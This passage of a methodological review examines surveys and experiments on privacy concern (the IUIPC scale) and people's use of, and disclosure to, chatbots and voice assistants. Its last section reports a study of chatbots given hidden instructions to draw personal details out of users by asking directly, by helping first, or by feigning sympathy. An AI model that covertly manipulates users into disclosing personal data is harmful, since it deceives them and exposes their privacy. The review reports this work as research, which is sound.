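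The total effect is about −0.19, so concern would matter considerably more than its direct coefficient suggests, though still much less than usefulness. But trust might come before concern. Rodríguez Cardona and colleagues cite work on healthcare chatbots by Laumer and colleagues, who found that more trust in the provider and the technology can reduce the privacy risk users perceive. If so, some of the −0.19 is an effect of trust.

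The German survey rules out a strong direct link. The standard error of the coefficient is about 0.05, so the true value plausibly lies between −0.11 and 0.07, a much narrower range than in the Indian survey. Rodríguez Cardona and colleagues suggest that Europe's data protection law, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's revenue, may have reassured people. This explanation fits poorly with their own finding that worried respondents trusted the chatbots much less, and a survey of one country after the law took effect can't test it.

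A second insurance survey seems to contradict the first. According to Leschanowsky and colleagues, Dekkal and colleagues found that creepiness significantly predicted trust in insurance chatbots, but privacy concern did not. Trust had no significant effect on adoption intention, and concern had only a marginal effect. The findings in *Creepiness* (Rajaobelina, Prom Tep and colleagues, 2021) could reconcile the two results on trust. In that study of 430 consumers and a simulated car insurance chatbot, privacy concern made the chatbot seem creepier, which reduced loyalty. If concern reduces trust partly by making a chatbot seem creepy, its estimated effect on trust will be smaller in a model that controls for creepiness.

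### The same people, three services

Kelly and colleagues asked each person about all three services, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of control variables. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Measure | Mental health care | Online shopping | Online banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy concern | 3.62 | 3.22 | 3.90 |
| Trust | 2.48 | 2.81 | 2.42 |
| Usefulness | 3.04 | 2.98 | 2.78 |
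| Intention | 2.44 | 2.68 | 2.48 |

People expected chatbots to be about as useful for mental health care as for shopping, but they were less inclined to use them for mental health care. They also worried more about privacy and trusted the chatbots less in that setting. The same people answered questions about both uses, so differences in age, personality or survey habits can't explain these results.

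Differences between the services can also affect people's willingness to use a chatbot. Someone may refuse to discuss depression with a chatbot because she doubts that it has a therapist's skill. About 70 people explained why they preferred a human. For mental health care, 32 comments were about inadequate skill, 16 about the loss of human contact and only three about privacy. The banking figures are also evidence against a large role for privacy, since people worried most about banking but were no less willing to use a chatbot for it than for mental health care.

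The IUIPC in its original wording gives each person one score for all products, so it can't detect a difference that the averages show, which is that the same person worries more when the chatbot belongs to a bank. Product-specific questions do detect it, but the answers also tend to correlate more strongly with answers about trust in the same product. A product-specific scale may therefore have a higher correlation with intention to use the chatbot than a general scale does, and still lose most of its coefficient in the full model, which includes trust.

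### A student survey of LLM users

Privacy concerns about a service chatbot that offers buttons are a poor guide to concerns about ChatGPT, where people choose how much to reveal. *Navigating privacy concerns in the age of large language models* (Schoemaker, 2024) applied the IUIPC to LLM chatbots. It is a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study, but it used all ten items and reports their wording.

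Schoemaker collected answers in April and May 2024 through personal contacts, social media and websites where people fill in one another's surveys. Of 269 responses, 155 were complete and came from people who had used an LLM. More than three quarters of these respondents were Dutch, more than half were students, and the average age was 28.5.

Schoemaker changed "companies" to LLMs or LLM companies in some of the items, and the result doesn't always make sense. The first awareness item is now about whether "large language models seeking information online" should disclose how they collect and use data. A respondent could take this to mean either OpenAI gathering her chats or ChatGPT searching the web. The third control item still refers to a marketing transaction, which has little to do with asking a chatbot for help with an essay.

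Despite this, the items formed the expected three groups, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 for collection, 0.75 for control and 0.71 for awareness. Of the two items Groß dropped, the third awareness item had the lowest loading of all ten (0.51), but the third control item had a high loading (0.81). However, Schoemaker used principal component analysis, which inflates loadings in much the same way as the method used in the Japanese survey, so the high loading doesn't refute Groß's criticism of the control item.

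Neither of the survey's two outcomes measured adoption. For one outcome, risk beliefs, respondents imagined a website that offered free membership of an LLM service in return for personal information. More concerned people saw more risk in this, as the original IUIPC model predicts. But the scenario resembles the web forms of 2004, and people may judge the risk of filling in a form quite differently from the risk of typing a question.

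The other outcome was attitude to LLMs, which had a weak negative link with privacy concern that was not statistically significant. Attitude is the thesis's closest measure of adoption, because one of its three items is about whether the respondent will use LLM technology in the future. The other two are about whether LLMs will improve the respondent's work and life. Schoemaker dropped a fourth item, about whether the technology is a threat to humans, because it fitted poorly with the rest. This made the scale more reliable but removed the only item about harm, which may well be the one most closely related to privacy concern.

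The sample is also small for detecting a correlation of the expected size. With 155 respondents, a survey has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22 and about a 50 percent chance of detecting one of 0.16. The correlations between concern and intention for service chatbots ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 in absolute value. Schoemaker could easily have missed a correlation as strong as the one for shopping.

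Schoemaker mainly studied AI literacy, which she measured by asking respondents to rate themselves on 31 statements about what they understand and can do. She tested whether any of its three parts was a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of a link between two others. Critical appraisal (judging AI applications and their results) and practical application changed the link between concern and attitude, but technical understanding did not. None of the three changed the link between concern and risk beliefs. The effect on attitude is plausible, since people who know how to keep personal details out of a prompt can worry about privacy and still like ChatGPT. However, a larger survey is needed to confirm it, because detecting a moderator usually takes many more respondents than detecting a simple correlation.

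### Users, refusers and the order of events

Schoemaker surveyed only people who had used an LLM, whereas most of the German respondents had never used an insurance chatbot. Surveying only users can weaken the correlation between privacy concern and the intention to use a chatbot. Suppose that concern and the intention to use ChatGPT correlate at −0.30 in a population, and that the half with the stronger intention become users. If both variables are normally distributed, the correlation among users would be about −0.19, because the survey excludes everyone with a low intention. A survey would need roughly 220 respondents instead of 85 to detect this weaker correlation with 80 percent probability.

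Privacy worries can still matter to people who already use a chatbot. *How Perceived Motivations Influence User Stickiness and Sustainable Engagement with AI-Powered Chatbots* (Pang, Hu and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 735 Chinese university students who had used text-based chatbots, with a focus mainly on customer service. Students who felt that chatbots invaded their privacy had a less favourable attitude to them, and a more favourable attitude predicted continued use. Leschanowsky and colleagues describe a similar result by Cheng and Jiang, in which perceived privacy risk reduced satisfaction and satisfaction supported continued use.

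These results don't conflict with the thesis as much as they seem to. A survey of 735 people can detect a correlation of about 0.10, less than half the size of the smallest one that Schoemaker's survey could reliably detect. Pang and colleagues also measured perceived invasion, which is more specific than what the IUIPC measures. It is discomfort at excessive or unauthorised access to one's data, so it includes a judgement about what the chatbots do. A person can score high on the IUIPC and still think that a particular chatbot behaves well.

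Deciding to keep using a chatbot is also different from deciding to start. Before people start, they can only guess what a chatbot will do with their data. Later, they have mostly seen nothing go wrong, which may reassure them even though it shows little about how long a company keeps their chats or who reads them.

This possibility makes one-time surveys hard to interpret. Imagine a company that gives 1,000 employees access to a new chatbot, then surveys them six months later:

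| | Worried about privacy | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot | 200 | 400 |
| Don't use it | 300 | 100 |

A third of the users are worried, compared with three quarters of the non-users. The obvious explanation is that worry kept people away. Perhaps 500 of the 1,000 employees were worried from the start, and only 200 of them tried the chatbot, compared with 400 of the other 500.

The same table could also result if worry had no effect on adoption. Suppose that 750 employees were worried at first, and that 60 percent of both the worried and the unworried tried the chatbot. That gives 450 worried users and 150 unworried ones. Over six months nothing bad happens, and 250 of the worried users stop worrying. The survey would then produce the same numbers. Stronger privacy protection might have won over some of the 300 worried employees who stayed away in the first case, but it would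 have won over nobody in the second.

More elaborate statistics don't solve this problem. Schoemaker found that critical thinking partly mediated the link between concern and attitude. In her model, concern affects critical thinking, which then affects attitude. It is at least as plausible that thinking critically makes people more concerned about privacy, and answers collected in a single sitting are consistent with both explanations.

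Surveying employees before they get access would distinguish the two histories, as long as the researchers also tracked those who never tried the chatbot. It still wouldn't prove that worry keeps people from using it. An employee who dislikes new technology in general may both worry about her data and ignore the chatbot, and she might still ignore it if the company promised to delete every chat.

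## Surveys of what people tell ChatGPT and similar chatbots

Asking people who already use ChatGPT every week whether they intend to adopt it tells us little. These users differ in what they type. An adoption survey counts both someone who has it polish emails about meetings and someone who tells it about a miscarriage as users. Disclosure is also the outcome in the IUIPC's original causal model.

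Only one of the surveys in this section gave people the whole IUIPC scale, and it did not test whether people with higher scores share less with chatbots.

### IUIPC-8 scores of users and non-users

*AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 422 English speakers around the world through Prolific. It compared 138 people who use only online services such as ChatGPT, 163 who run a language model on their own computer (122 of whom also use online services) and 121 who use no chatbot.

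In a screening survey of 1,993 people, 36 percent of those who used online services said they also ran a model themselves. That share seems suspiciously large, since running a model requires a download of several gigabytes and some technical skill. The question included a warning that ChatGPT's phone app didn't count, but some respondents probably misread it.

Near the end of the survey, everyone answered the eight items of the IUIPC-8:

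| Subscale: mean (standard deviation) | Online services only | Own model | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 4.55 (1.76) | 4.66 (1.25) | 4.75 (1.31) |
| Control | 4.75 (1.02) | 4.79 (1.08) | 4.93 (1.01) |
| Awareness | 5.38 (0.82) | 5.17 (0.77) | 5.48 (0.82) |

Zufferey and colleagues report "weak evidence" (p below 0.1) that people who use only online services score lower than non-users on collection and control. The figures in the table don't support even that. The difference in collection is 0.20, and its standard error is

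√(1.76²/138 + 1.31²/121) = 0.19

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 30 percent of the time. For control, the figure is about 16 percent. The third reported difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People with their own model scored 0.31 lower on awareness than non-users, a gap of more than three standard errors. But the awareness items in the IUIPC-8 are statements of principle, so this difference is weak evidence about how worried people are.

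All the averages are about a point lower than in other samples. Adding one point to each would bring them close to the averages for the American households that Malhotra and colleagues interviewed, so the scale may have run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7. That wouldn't affect the comparison between groups, but it would mislead anyone comparing these averages with another study's.

### Worry about particular kinds of data

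The same people also rated, from 1 to 5, how worried they would be if an online chatbot service had access to each of 20 kinds of data. Users and non-users differed much more on these questions, at least for some kinds of data. About 74 percent of non-users were at least moderately worried about information on their physical health, compared with 49 percent of people who used only online services.

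We can compare this gap with the IUIPC results by dividing each difference by the standard deviation. The gap in worry about health data is about 0.54 standard deviations. The gaps between the same two groups on the IUIPC-8 are 0.13 for collection, 0.18 for control and 0.12 for awareness.

The advantage of specific questions depends on the kind of data, though. All five kinds of data about health and lifestyle showed a significant gap, but religion and political views showed almost none. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because people who dislike chatbots may say they would worry about giving them any data. Users may have worried just as much before they started using chatbots.

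Concrete wording also changed the answers. Among people who used only online services, 38 percent would be very or extremely comfortable telling a chatbot where they stood on the political spectrum, but 20 percent would be comfortable sharing a list of their votes and the parties they had supported. The IUIPC uses the general phrase "personal information," so respondents may have either in mind.

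Of the 103 non-users who explained in their own words why they didn't use chatbots, 65 percent said they had no need or opportunity, and only about 10 percent mentioned a lack of trust. Yet 53 percent of users said that privacy problems would make them stop using chatbots. The order of the questions may explain much of this difference, because non-users gave their reasons at the start of the survey, while users answered after more than forty questions about their personal data.

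### What users have shared and what they would share

Users of online services also rated how often they shared each of the 20 kinds of data, from "never" to "usually". Zufferey and colleagues told them to think only of occasions when the information would have been relevant. Users who had never had such an occasion still had to answer "never", so that answer doesn't distinguish them from users who chose not to share.

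A British survey helps to separate the two. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 adults who used an LLM chatbot at least monthly, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Respondents rated how willing they would be to share 12 kinds of information, assuming that it was relevant to their task. The categories in the two surveys are similar but not identical:

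| Kind of information | Never shared, online services only (Zufferey and colleagues) | Never shared, online services and own model (Zufferey and colleagues) | Not at all willing to share (Malki and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, email or other identifiers | 78% | 66% | 66% |
| Religion | 62% | 30% | 17% |
| Wealth, or budget and purchases | 62% | 36% | 28% |
| Sexual orientation | 53% | 33% | 14% |
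| Family and relationships | 51% | 25% | 33% |
| Physical health | 39% | 18% | 21% |

The difference between not having shared something and being unwilling to share it is clearest for religion. Most people who used only online services had never mentioned their religion, but 62 percent of them were not at all worried about a chatbot service knowing it, and few British users would refuse to say. Most people who hadn't mentioned it had probably never needed to. Unwillingness is a more likely reason for not sharing names and email addresses. Two thirds of the British users were not at all willing to share them, though most of these users must already have given the company an email address to open an account.

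Willingness to share also varies within a category. In the British survey, 28 percent of respondents were not at all willing to share their budget and purchases, compared with 51 percent for a credit score and 93 percent for banking details. Answers to a question about "financial information" in general could therefore vary widely, depending on which of these respondents had in mind.

People who also ran their own model had shared more of nearly every kind of information with online services than people who used only those services. The gap was widest for mental health. Among people who used only online services, 54 percent had never shared anything about it, compared with 20 percent of those who also ran their own model. This is surprising because half of those who ran their own model gave privacy as a reason for doing so. More than 70 percent of people with their own model also used an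 online service daily, compared with 42 percent of online-only users, and 40 percent used one for emotional support, compared with 12 percent.

Nationality explains some of the difference between the two groups of users, since South Africans were especially likely to report having their own model and tended to share more than Europeans. But Zufferey and colleagues found the same difference in every region they studied, so nationality can't explain all of it.

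### Do people with higher scores share less?

Zufferey and colleagues compare groups but report no test of whether individuals with higher IUIPC-8 scores share less. They describe users' concerns and sharing as "well-aligned", and elsewhere suggest that the privacy paradox may explain why some people with their own model share so much.

The group averages are consistent with both views. People with their own model scored about the same on collection as those who used only online services, but shared far more. This could happen if concern were unrelated to sharing, but also if worried people shared less than unworried people within each group. For example, suppose half of each group is worried. In the first group, worried people share 10 of the 20 kinds of data and the others share 12. In the second, worried people share 4 and the others share 6. Average concern is then identical in the two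 groups, while average sharing differs by six kinds of data.

The published IUIPC averages are also limited as evidence on sharing because they include the 41 people who use only their own model and so don't appear in the figures on what people tell online services.

The data are public, so anyone could run the missing test. With 260 users of online services, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.17. The sample is therefore large enough to detect a link as strong as the one in the Japanese survey by Pape and colleagues, where collection scores correlated at −0.27 with willingness to share personal information. The same people also rated their worry about each kind of data, so the test could check whether the IUIPC-8 helps predict who has discussed their mental health, even after accounting for how much they mind a chatbot service having that information.

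### Predictions by language models

*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) reuses some of these answers to examine whether a language model can stand in for a particular person in privacy research. If it can, designers might test a new assistant on simulated users before paying for a survey of real ones.

PrivacySIM is a set of tests containing the answers of 1,000 people, 200 from each of five surveys. A language model reads some information about a person and predicts that person's answers to seven or ten questions about data. The researchers can include or leave out the person's demographics, experience with AI, and privacy attitudes. For the 200 people from the survey by Zufferey and colleagues, the privacy attitudes are their answers to the eight IUIPC items. The model predicts how often they share ten of the survey's 20 kinds of data, including passwords, wealth and religion but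 not health or emotions.

On questions with four or five possible answers, a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly. Averaged over all five surveys, the percentages of correct predictions for two of the nine models were:

| Information about the person | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| Experience with AI | 39.3 | 37.8 |
| Privacy attitudes | 38.6 | 38.0 |
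| Both | 40.3 | 39.0 |

The attitude answers alone added 1.5 points for one model and 2.2 for the other. They added only about one point when the model already had information about the person's experience with AI. Larger models and longer reasoning made little difference, so a lack of computing power probably does not explain the small gains.

Flemings and Annavaram attribute their results to the privacy paradox, but those results are poor evidence about the IUIPC. Only one of the five surveys used the scale. The others used their own attitude questions, and some of their outcomes were not about sharing. One of these outcomes was whether chatbots with access to group chats would raise the respondent's privacy concerns, which is another attitude.

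The scoring also makes it hard for any measure of concern to look useful. Suppose half of all users have told a chatbot about their family, and concern correlates at −0.20 with the tendency to share. If we guess "never" for everyone with above-average concern and "has shared" for everyone else, we will be right about 56 percent of the time instead of 50. But 92 percent of people who used only online services had never shared passwords. The best guess for passwords is "never" even for people with very little concern, so a correlation of the same strength doesn't improve the guesses.

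The results for the survey that did use the IUIPC-8 fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, predicted 51.8 percent of those answers correctly when given both respondents' experience and their attitudes. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have scored 54.5 percent. This baseline has an advantage, because finding the most common answers requires seeing people's responses first, but the comparison shows that the score depends much more on the question than on the person.

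A language model may also use the attitude answers badly. It had no examples showing how strongly concern and sharing are related, so its predictions depended on assumptions. If it predicted that everyone bothered by data collection shares nothing, it would be wrong about many of them even if concern and sharing were moderately related. A regression fitted to the data would avoid this problem.

One result suggests that privacy concern has some predictive value. For people with high concern and moderate experience with AI, giving the models their attitudes and experience raised accuracy from 33.9 to 42.4 percent. For people with low concern and a lot of experience, it rose only from 35.4 to 36.5 percent. Without any information about a person, the models defaulted to an average user, which Flemings and Annavaram say is a poor guess for concerned people because they are more restrictive in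 practice. These figures combine different attitude questions from five surveys, so they can't show that the IUIPC items were responsible for the improvement.

### Opting out and reading the policy

Besides typing less, users can protect their privacy by deleting chats or stopping a company from training on them. Malki and colleagues considered using the IUIPC in their survey of these habits but decided against it because they judged it too general and didn't want to prompt respondents by mentioning privacy. Their study therefore belongs in the "cited only" group.

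They listed eight protective steps, of which the average respondent had taken 1.4:

| Step | Share of the 211 British users |
|---|---|
| Deleted chat history | 31% |
| Removed sensitive information from prompts | 27% |
| Learned about the app's privacy from blogs or forums | 26% |
| Read the privacy policy or terms of use | 24% |
| Opted out of model training | 7% |

The 7 percent who had opted out amounts to 15 people. This isn't a clear example of the privacy paradox, because only 29 percent of respondents had known that they could opt out. Even among those, most hadn't done so. (The paper puts the share at three quarters but gives the numbers as 41 out of 61, which is two thirds.) But 74 percent of respondents were not at all or only slightly concerned about the training, and leaving it switched on is consistent with that attitude.

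Some of this calm may come from misunderstanding how models retain data. When asked what opting out does, 54 percent of respondents correctly answered that their data would no longer train future models but that what the model had already learned would remain. Another 36 percent thought opting out would remove what the model had already learned, and 10 percent thought the setting did nothing. And 43 percent expected that deleting their chats would, within days, remove what the model had learned from them.

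Malki and colleagues also asked how concerned people were about ten scenarios. The share who gave one of the top two answers on the five-point scale varied enormously:

| Scenario | Highly concerned |
|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 9% |
| The company's staff read a chat | 25% |
| Advertisers use a person's health questions to target her | 52% |
| A person's requests for budgeting advice affect her credit score | 59% |
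| A cyberattack puts chats, names and email addresses online | 63% |

The IUIPC can't show this pattern, because its items don't distinguish between uses of data.

People who used chatbots for work had about 7.5 times the odds of having opted out, but only 15 people had opted out, so estimates like this are very unstable. The written comments are more informative about why people don't protect themselves. Six respondents said vaguer prompts got them less useful answers. Others had given up because their data was already "all over the Internet".

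American users seem no keener on privacy policies. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 people with questions they wrote themselves, most of them answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.38 for reviewing LLM chatbots' policies and 2.30 for feeling well informed about how these chatbots handle data. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and personal contacts. About 61 percent were under 35, and more than four in five had a degree, so the general public may well read the policies even less.

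Gumusel and colleagues asked how likely people were to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, and 41 percent said they were likely or very likely to do so. This doesn't contradict the British figure of 7 percent, which counts only people who had actually opted out of training. The 41 percent were describing what they might do, which could involve any privacy setting and could mean just looking at it.

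### Sensitive subjects

Of the American respondents, 61 percent were uncomfortable sharing personal information with chatbots and 20 percent were comfortable. They also picked from a list the kinds of information they were most hesitant to share. They most often chose credit card numbers (95 percent), social security numbers (91 percent) and phone numbers (83 percent). Seventy percent chose medical information, but only 29 percent chose income and 19 percent chose religion.

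A second list covered personal favourites. The questionnaire again asked what people were "most hesitant" to share, but Gumusel and colleagues misread the percentages as measuring willingness. They conclude that people are more willing to name a favourite family member (35 percent) than a favourite snack (5 percent). Given the question's wording, the results support the opposite and much more plausible conclusion, that people are more reluctant to name the family member. The same mistake may affect the paper's claims about which groups disclose more, such as the claim that LGBTQ+ users are more likely to share their social security numbers.

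The American figure for medical information looks very different from the one in the British survey, in which only 21 percent were not at all willing to share their health and medical history. Differences in wording explain at least part of the gap. British respondents assumed the information was relevant to their task. Americans saw "medical information" in a list with no task attached, and could tick it even if they would share it after some hesitation.

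*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 47 percent reported discussing health or wellness with it, 35 percent personal finances and 13 percent legal questions. Yet 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than said the same of emails or social media posts.

The two percentages imply only that at least 29 percent of respondents (82 + 47 − 100) both considered chatbot conversations sensitive and discussed their health. Those answers are consistent, since a conversation may be sensitive precisely because it is about an illness. The survey also didn't measure whether these people expected disclosure to harm them more than it helped. Tran and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour.

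The only attitude question in the survey that closely resembles the IUIPC is nearly identical to its fourth collection item, about online companies collecting too much information. It was one of five statements that respondents rated from 0 to 100. Tran and colleagues took their general privacy questions from a study of social media, so at most they borrowed the item from the IUIPC indirectly. Respondents also agreed on average that they had privacy concerns about ChatGPT. Tran and colleagues call these concerns strong, but their test statistic implies an average about half a standard deviation above neutral.

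The main part of the survey tested which uses of their conversations people would accept. Each respondent rated 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT history. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying information made a use more acceptable. Neither the purpose nor the type of recipient, such as a hospital or a technology company, had a detectable effect.

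This seems to conflict with the British survey, in which concern depended heavily on what happened to the data. The scenarios differ in an important way, however. The British ones described consequences, such as damage to a person's credit score, while the American ones gave a purpose, such as personalised advertising, and left the consequences open. People may care about the harm more than about the purpose that leads to it. (In their summary of this survey, Flemings and Annavaram wrongly report that the recipient and purpose mattered a great deal.)

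The importance of consent fits the IUIPC's control subscale. Anonymisation and identifying details also made a difference, but the scale has no item on either, so respondents cannot indicate that they would happily donate their chats to research once their names were removed.

### Relying on people's own reports

All of these figures for disclosure and protection are self-reported, and some respondents probably exaggerate their caution. Malki and colleagues found that 24 percent of their respondents reported reading the privacy policy. They consider this surprisingly high, since an earlier British study of internet users found that fewer than 1 percent clicked on such policies. Their respondents may have counted a summary or a help page as the policy.

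This kind of error could create a negative correlation between concern and disclosure even if concern had no effect on what people typed, because people who want to appear careful may overstate their worry and understate how much they share. Forgetting would instead weaken the correlation.

People may also fail to notice what they have shared. An office worker might paste a long email thread into ChatGPT for a summary without noticing that it includes her phone number and a colleague's explanation of his sick leave. She could then honestly answer in a survey that she never shares contact details or health information with chatbots. Tran and colleagues cite analyses of real chat logs that found email addresses, health conditions and even passport numbers.

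## Experiments on privacy concern and willingness to share

Experiments avoid some of the problems with surveys, because researchers can change what people see and then record what they do. Suppose Amazon tosses a coin for each of 400 Echo owners. Owners who get heads see a notice that staff listen to some recordings, and the others don't. The coin toss puts roughly equal numbers of worried owners in each group. If 45 percent of the owners who saw the notice agree to share their recordings, against 60 percent of the rest, the notice very probably caused the difference.

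Researchers cannot randomly assign people a level of privacy concern. They can measure concern beforehand as a lasting trait, which is how Groß interprets the IUIPC, and check whether people with high scores share less. Or they can treat concern as a reaction and ask about it after people have seen the notice. Either way, the link between concern and sharing remains a correlation, even within an experiment.

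### The IUIPC and the risks people accept

Weiss and colleagues compared people's IUIPC scores with their choices in an experiment. In November 2022, 311 people, most of them British, answered the ten IUIPC items and then made 225 choices about sharing data. The researchers randomly assigned 147 of them to imagine that their doctor wanted to pass their medical record to a non-profit organisation for research. The other 164 imagined that a non-profit wanted their last 30 days of messenger conversations to build a free language-learning app. Neither scenario involved a chatbot, and participants did not hand over any data.

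Each choice came with a stated risk, such as "In 1 out of 100 cases data misuse can occur". Participants pressed one arrow key to share and another to refuse.

The risks came from differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to an analysis so that the results reveal little about any one person. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets how much the results may reveal, and a lower ε means more noise and more privacy. In the worst case, an attacker who tries to work out whose data an organisation holds succeeds with probability

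1 / (1 + (n − 1) × e^−ε)

where n is the number of people in the data set. Without the results, the attacker could only guess, with a 1/n chance of success. The stated risk is the improvement over guessing, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 people and an ε of 2, the attacker's chance is 0.0073, compared with 0.001 for a guess, so the risk is

(0.0073 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001) = 0.0063

or about 1 in 158. "Misuse" is a loose word for this, because the number describes how easily an attacker could identify people and not what the attacker would do next.

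The experiment combined five data set sizes with nine values of ε and showed each combination five times. For each participant, Weiss and colleagues estimated the ε at which sharing gave way to refusing. They conclude that no single ε is acceptable in general, because the threshold rises steeply with the size of the data set. Much of that is arithmetic, since the same ε produces a smaller stated risk when more people are in the data. Converting their thresholds back into stated risks gives a steadier picture:

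| People in the data set | Highest risk that most would accept: medical record | Highest risk that most would accept: messenger chats |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 260,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 520,000 |

For messenger chats, people wanted the risk to be 14 to 20 times smaller. Weiss and colleagues infer that people consider chats more sensitive than medical records. That may be true, but the scenarios also differed in who was asking and why. Many people would accept more risk to help their own doctor and medical research than to help a language app.

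IUIPC scores made much less difference. They correlated at −0.16 with the ε that people accepted (p = 0.006), so more concerned people accepted slightly less risk. The true correlation plausibly lies between −0.27 and −0.05. A correlation of −0.16 means that concern accounts for under 3 percent of the variance in people's thresholds. Web skills had no significant link with the thresholds.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.93 between ε and the share of refusals, which isn't comparable to the −0.16. The 0.93 comes from nine averages, one for each value of ε. Averaging removes almost all the differences between people, which the −0.16 includes because it comes from 311 individuals.

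The experiment may somewhat understate the role of concern. It pools two scenarios with very different thresholds and uses a single IUIPC score, although in Japan the collection subscale predicted willingness to share better than the other two did. Some thresholds must also be imprecise, because a person who refuses every time has no switching point to estimate. On the other hand, people answered the IUIPC just before making their choices, and some may have tried to be consistent with their answers, which would overstate the role of concern.

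The median participant finished in just under ten minutes, which leaves less than three seconds for each choice. At that speed, people probably applied a simple rule, such as refusing anything riskier than 1 in 100,000. The results are good evidence about how people respond to a stated risk, but people who use Alexa or ChatGPT don't see a stated risk.

### Telling people that humans review recordings

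In *Beyond Privacy Concerns*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, Brown (2023) treated concern mainly as a reaction. He studied how people respond when they learn that humans listen to voice recordings to train the software. The 499 participants were Americans who knew or used voice assistants, and 72 percent used one at least once a day. To avoid prompting them to think about privacy, Brown advertised the experiment as a study of websites and smart speakers.

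Participants imagined that they had just bought a smart speaker. They then looked at a product page, a page about the cloud company that would store their recordings, and three pages of privacy policy. Brown randomly varied four things:

- whether the policy mentioned human reviewers openly, in wording taken from Amazon, or only in veiled terms
- whether the speaker came from Amazon or from the Chinese company Alibaba
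- which of these two companies stored the recordings
- whether participants got clear explanations of the policy or only boxes that drew attention to important passages

This makes 16 groups. Another group saw a generic speaker and a policy that didn't mention human review. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to share their voice data, for example to improve speech recognition.

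Brown measured privacy concern with items from a scale for mobile apps and used only the awareness items from the IUIPC, as a control variable. The awareness items averaged 6.31 out of 7, close to the maximum, as usual.

People who believed more strongly that humans were involved were more concerned about privacy, saw more risk and were less willing to share. In the statistical model, concern and perceived risk both mediated the link between that belief and willingness to share. The open or veiled wording and the choice of company also had significant effects on people's privacy decisions. But a significant effect needn't be large. With 227 people seeing the veiled wording and 223 the open one, there was an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of only a quarter of a standard deviation between the two groups.

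The policy's wording was randomly assigned, but the mediation result depends on people's beliefs, which were not. Someone who already distrusts Amazon may both suspect that staff are listening and refuse to share, whatever the policy says. Brown also measured concern after people had read the policy and stated their willingness to share, so some may have reported concerns that justified the answer they had just given.

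Participants also had to answer questions about what they had read, including whether humans were involved. Anyone who answered wrongly saw the pages again, and Brown excluded those who failed a second time. If the veiled wording was harder to notice, the exclusions could have left more careful readers in that group and undone some of the benefit of random assignment. The two groups were almost equal in size, which suggests that the problem was small. Because of the exclusions, however, the results describe people who read privacy policies attentively, which few users do.

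Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan Canli ran two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 people in total. Consumers trusted a brand less after disclosing information to AI than after disclosing it to humans, because they assumed that AI would pass the information to a larger audience. The drop in trust was larger among people who were more concerned about their data. These results and those on Alexa's human reviewers both make sense if people mainly object to extra listeners, since a reviewer adds to Alexa's audience and an AI system may seem to have an audience of unknown size. Concern moderated people's reaction to the design here, an effect that a simple correlation between concern and disclosure can miss.

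### A familiar bank and an invented one

Lappeman, Marlie and colleagues (2023), in *Trust and digital privacy*, tested in South Africa whether a bank's brand reassures people who use its chatbot. One group saw a chatbot with the name of their preferred bank, and the other saw it with the name of a fictitious bank. People who saw their preferred bank's name disclosed less and trusted the brand less. In both groups, people who were more concerned about privacy disclosed less.

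However, a banking app that hid its logo would not get its customers to share more. People risk nothing by being open with an invented bank, because it can't lose their money or sell their data. Customers of a real bank may remember its fees, call centre or last data breach.

The design is also weak. Lappeman and colleagues call it "pre-experimental", a term for designs that lack the safeguards of a true experiment, usually including random assignment. They found participants by snowball sampling, in which people recruit others they know, so the groups may have differed before anyone saw a chatbot. The negative link with concern is more believable because it appeared in both groups, but surveys had already found correlations like it.

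### Chatbots designed to collect personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) had people talk to real chatbots, which gives better evidence than asking them to imagine a conversation. They randomly assigned 502 participants to one of 12 chatbots, nine of which had hidden instructions to collect personal details. They told participants only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and explained its real purpose at the end.

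The chatbots followed four approaches, each running on three language models. The benign version had no instructions to collect anything. The direct version asked for personal details, the user-benefit version was meant to help first and then ask, and the reciprocal version was sympathetic and supportive as well. Software counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with a researcher's coding of 60 conversations.

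| Chatbot | Personal information disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least, mostly close to none | Lower | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | Lower | 4 |
| Direct | Most | Higher | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, about the same as direct | Higher | 17 |

The test statistic for the amount disclosed allows a rough estimate of the size of the effect. It was 218.96 for four groups and 502 people, which implies that the approach accounted for

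(218.96 − 4 + 1) / (502 − 4) = 43 percent

of the variation in how people ranked on disclosure. This is enormous by the standards of privacy research, but the benign chatbot made no request for personal data in about 85 percent of conversations. Most people don't tell a stranger their age and job until the stranger asks. A large part of the 43 percent must therefore be the effect of asking at all, and only some of it the effect of how the chatbot asked.

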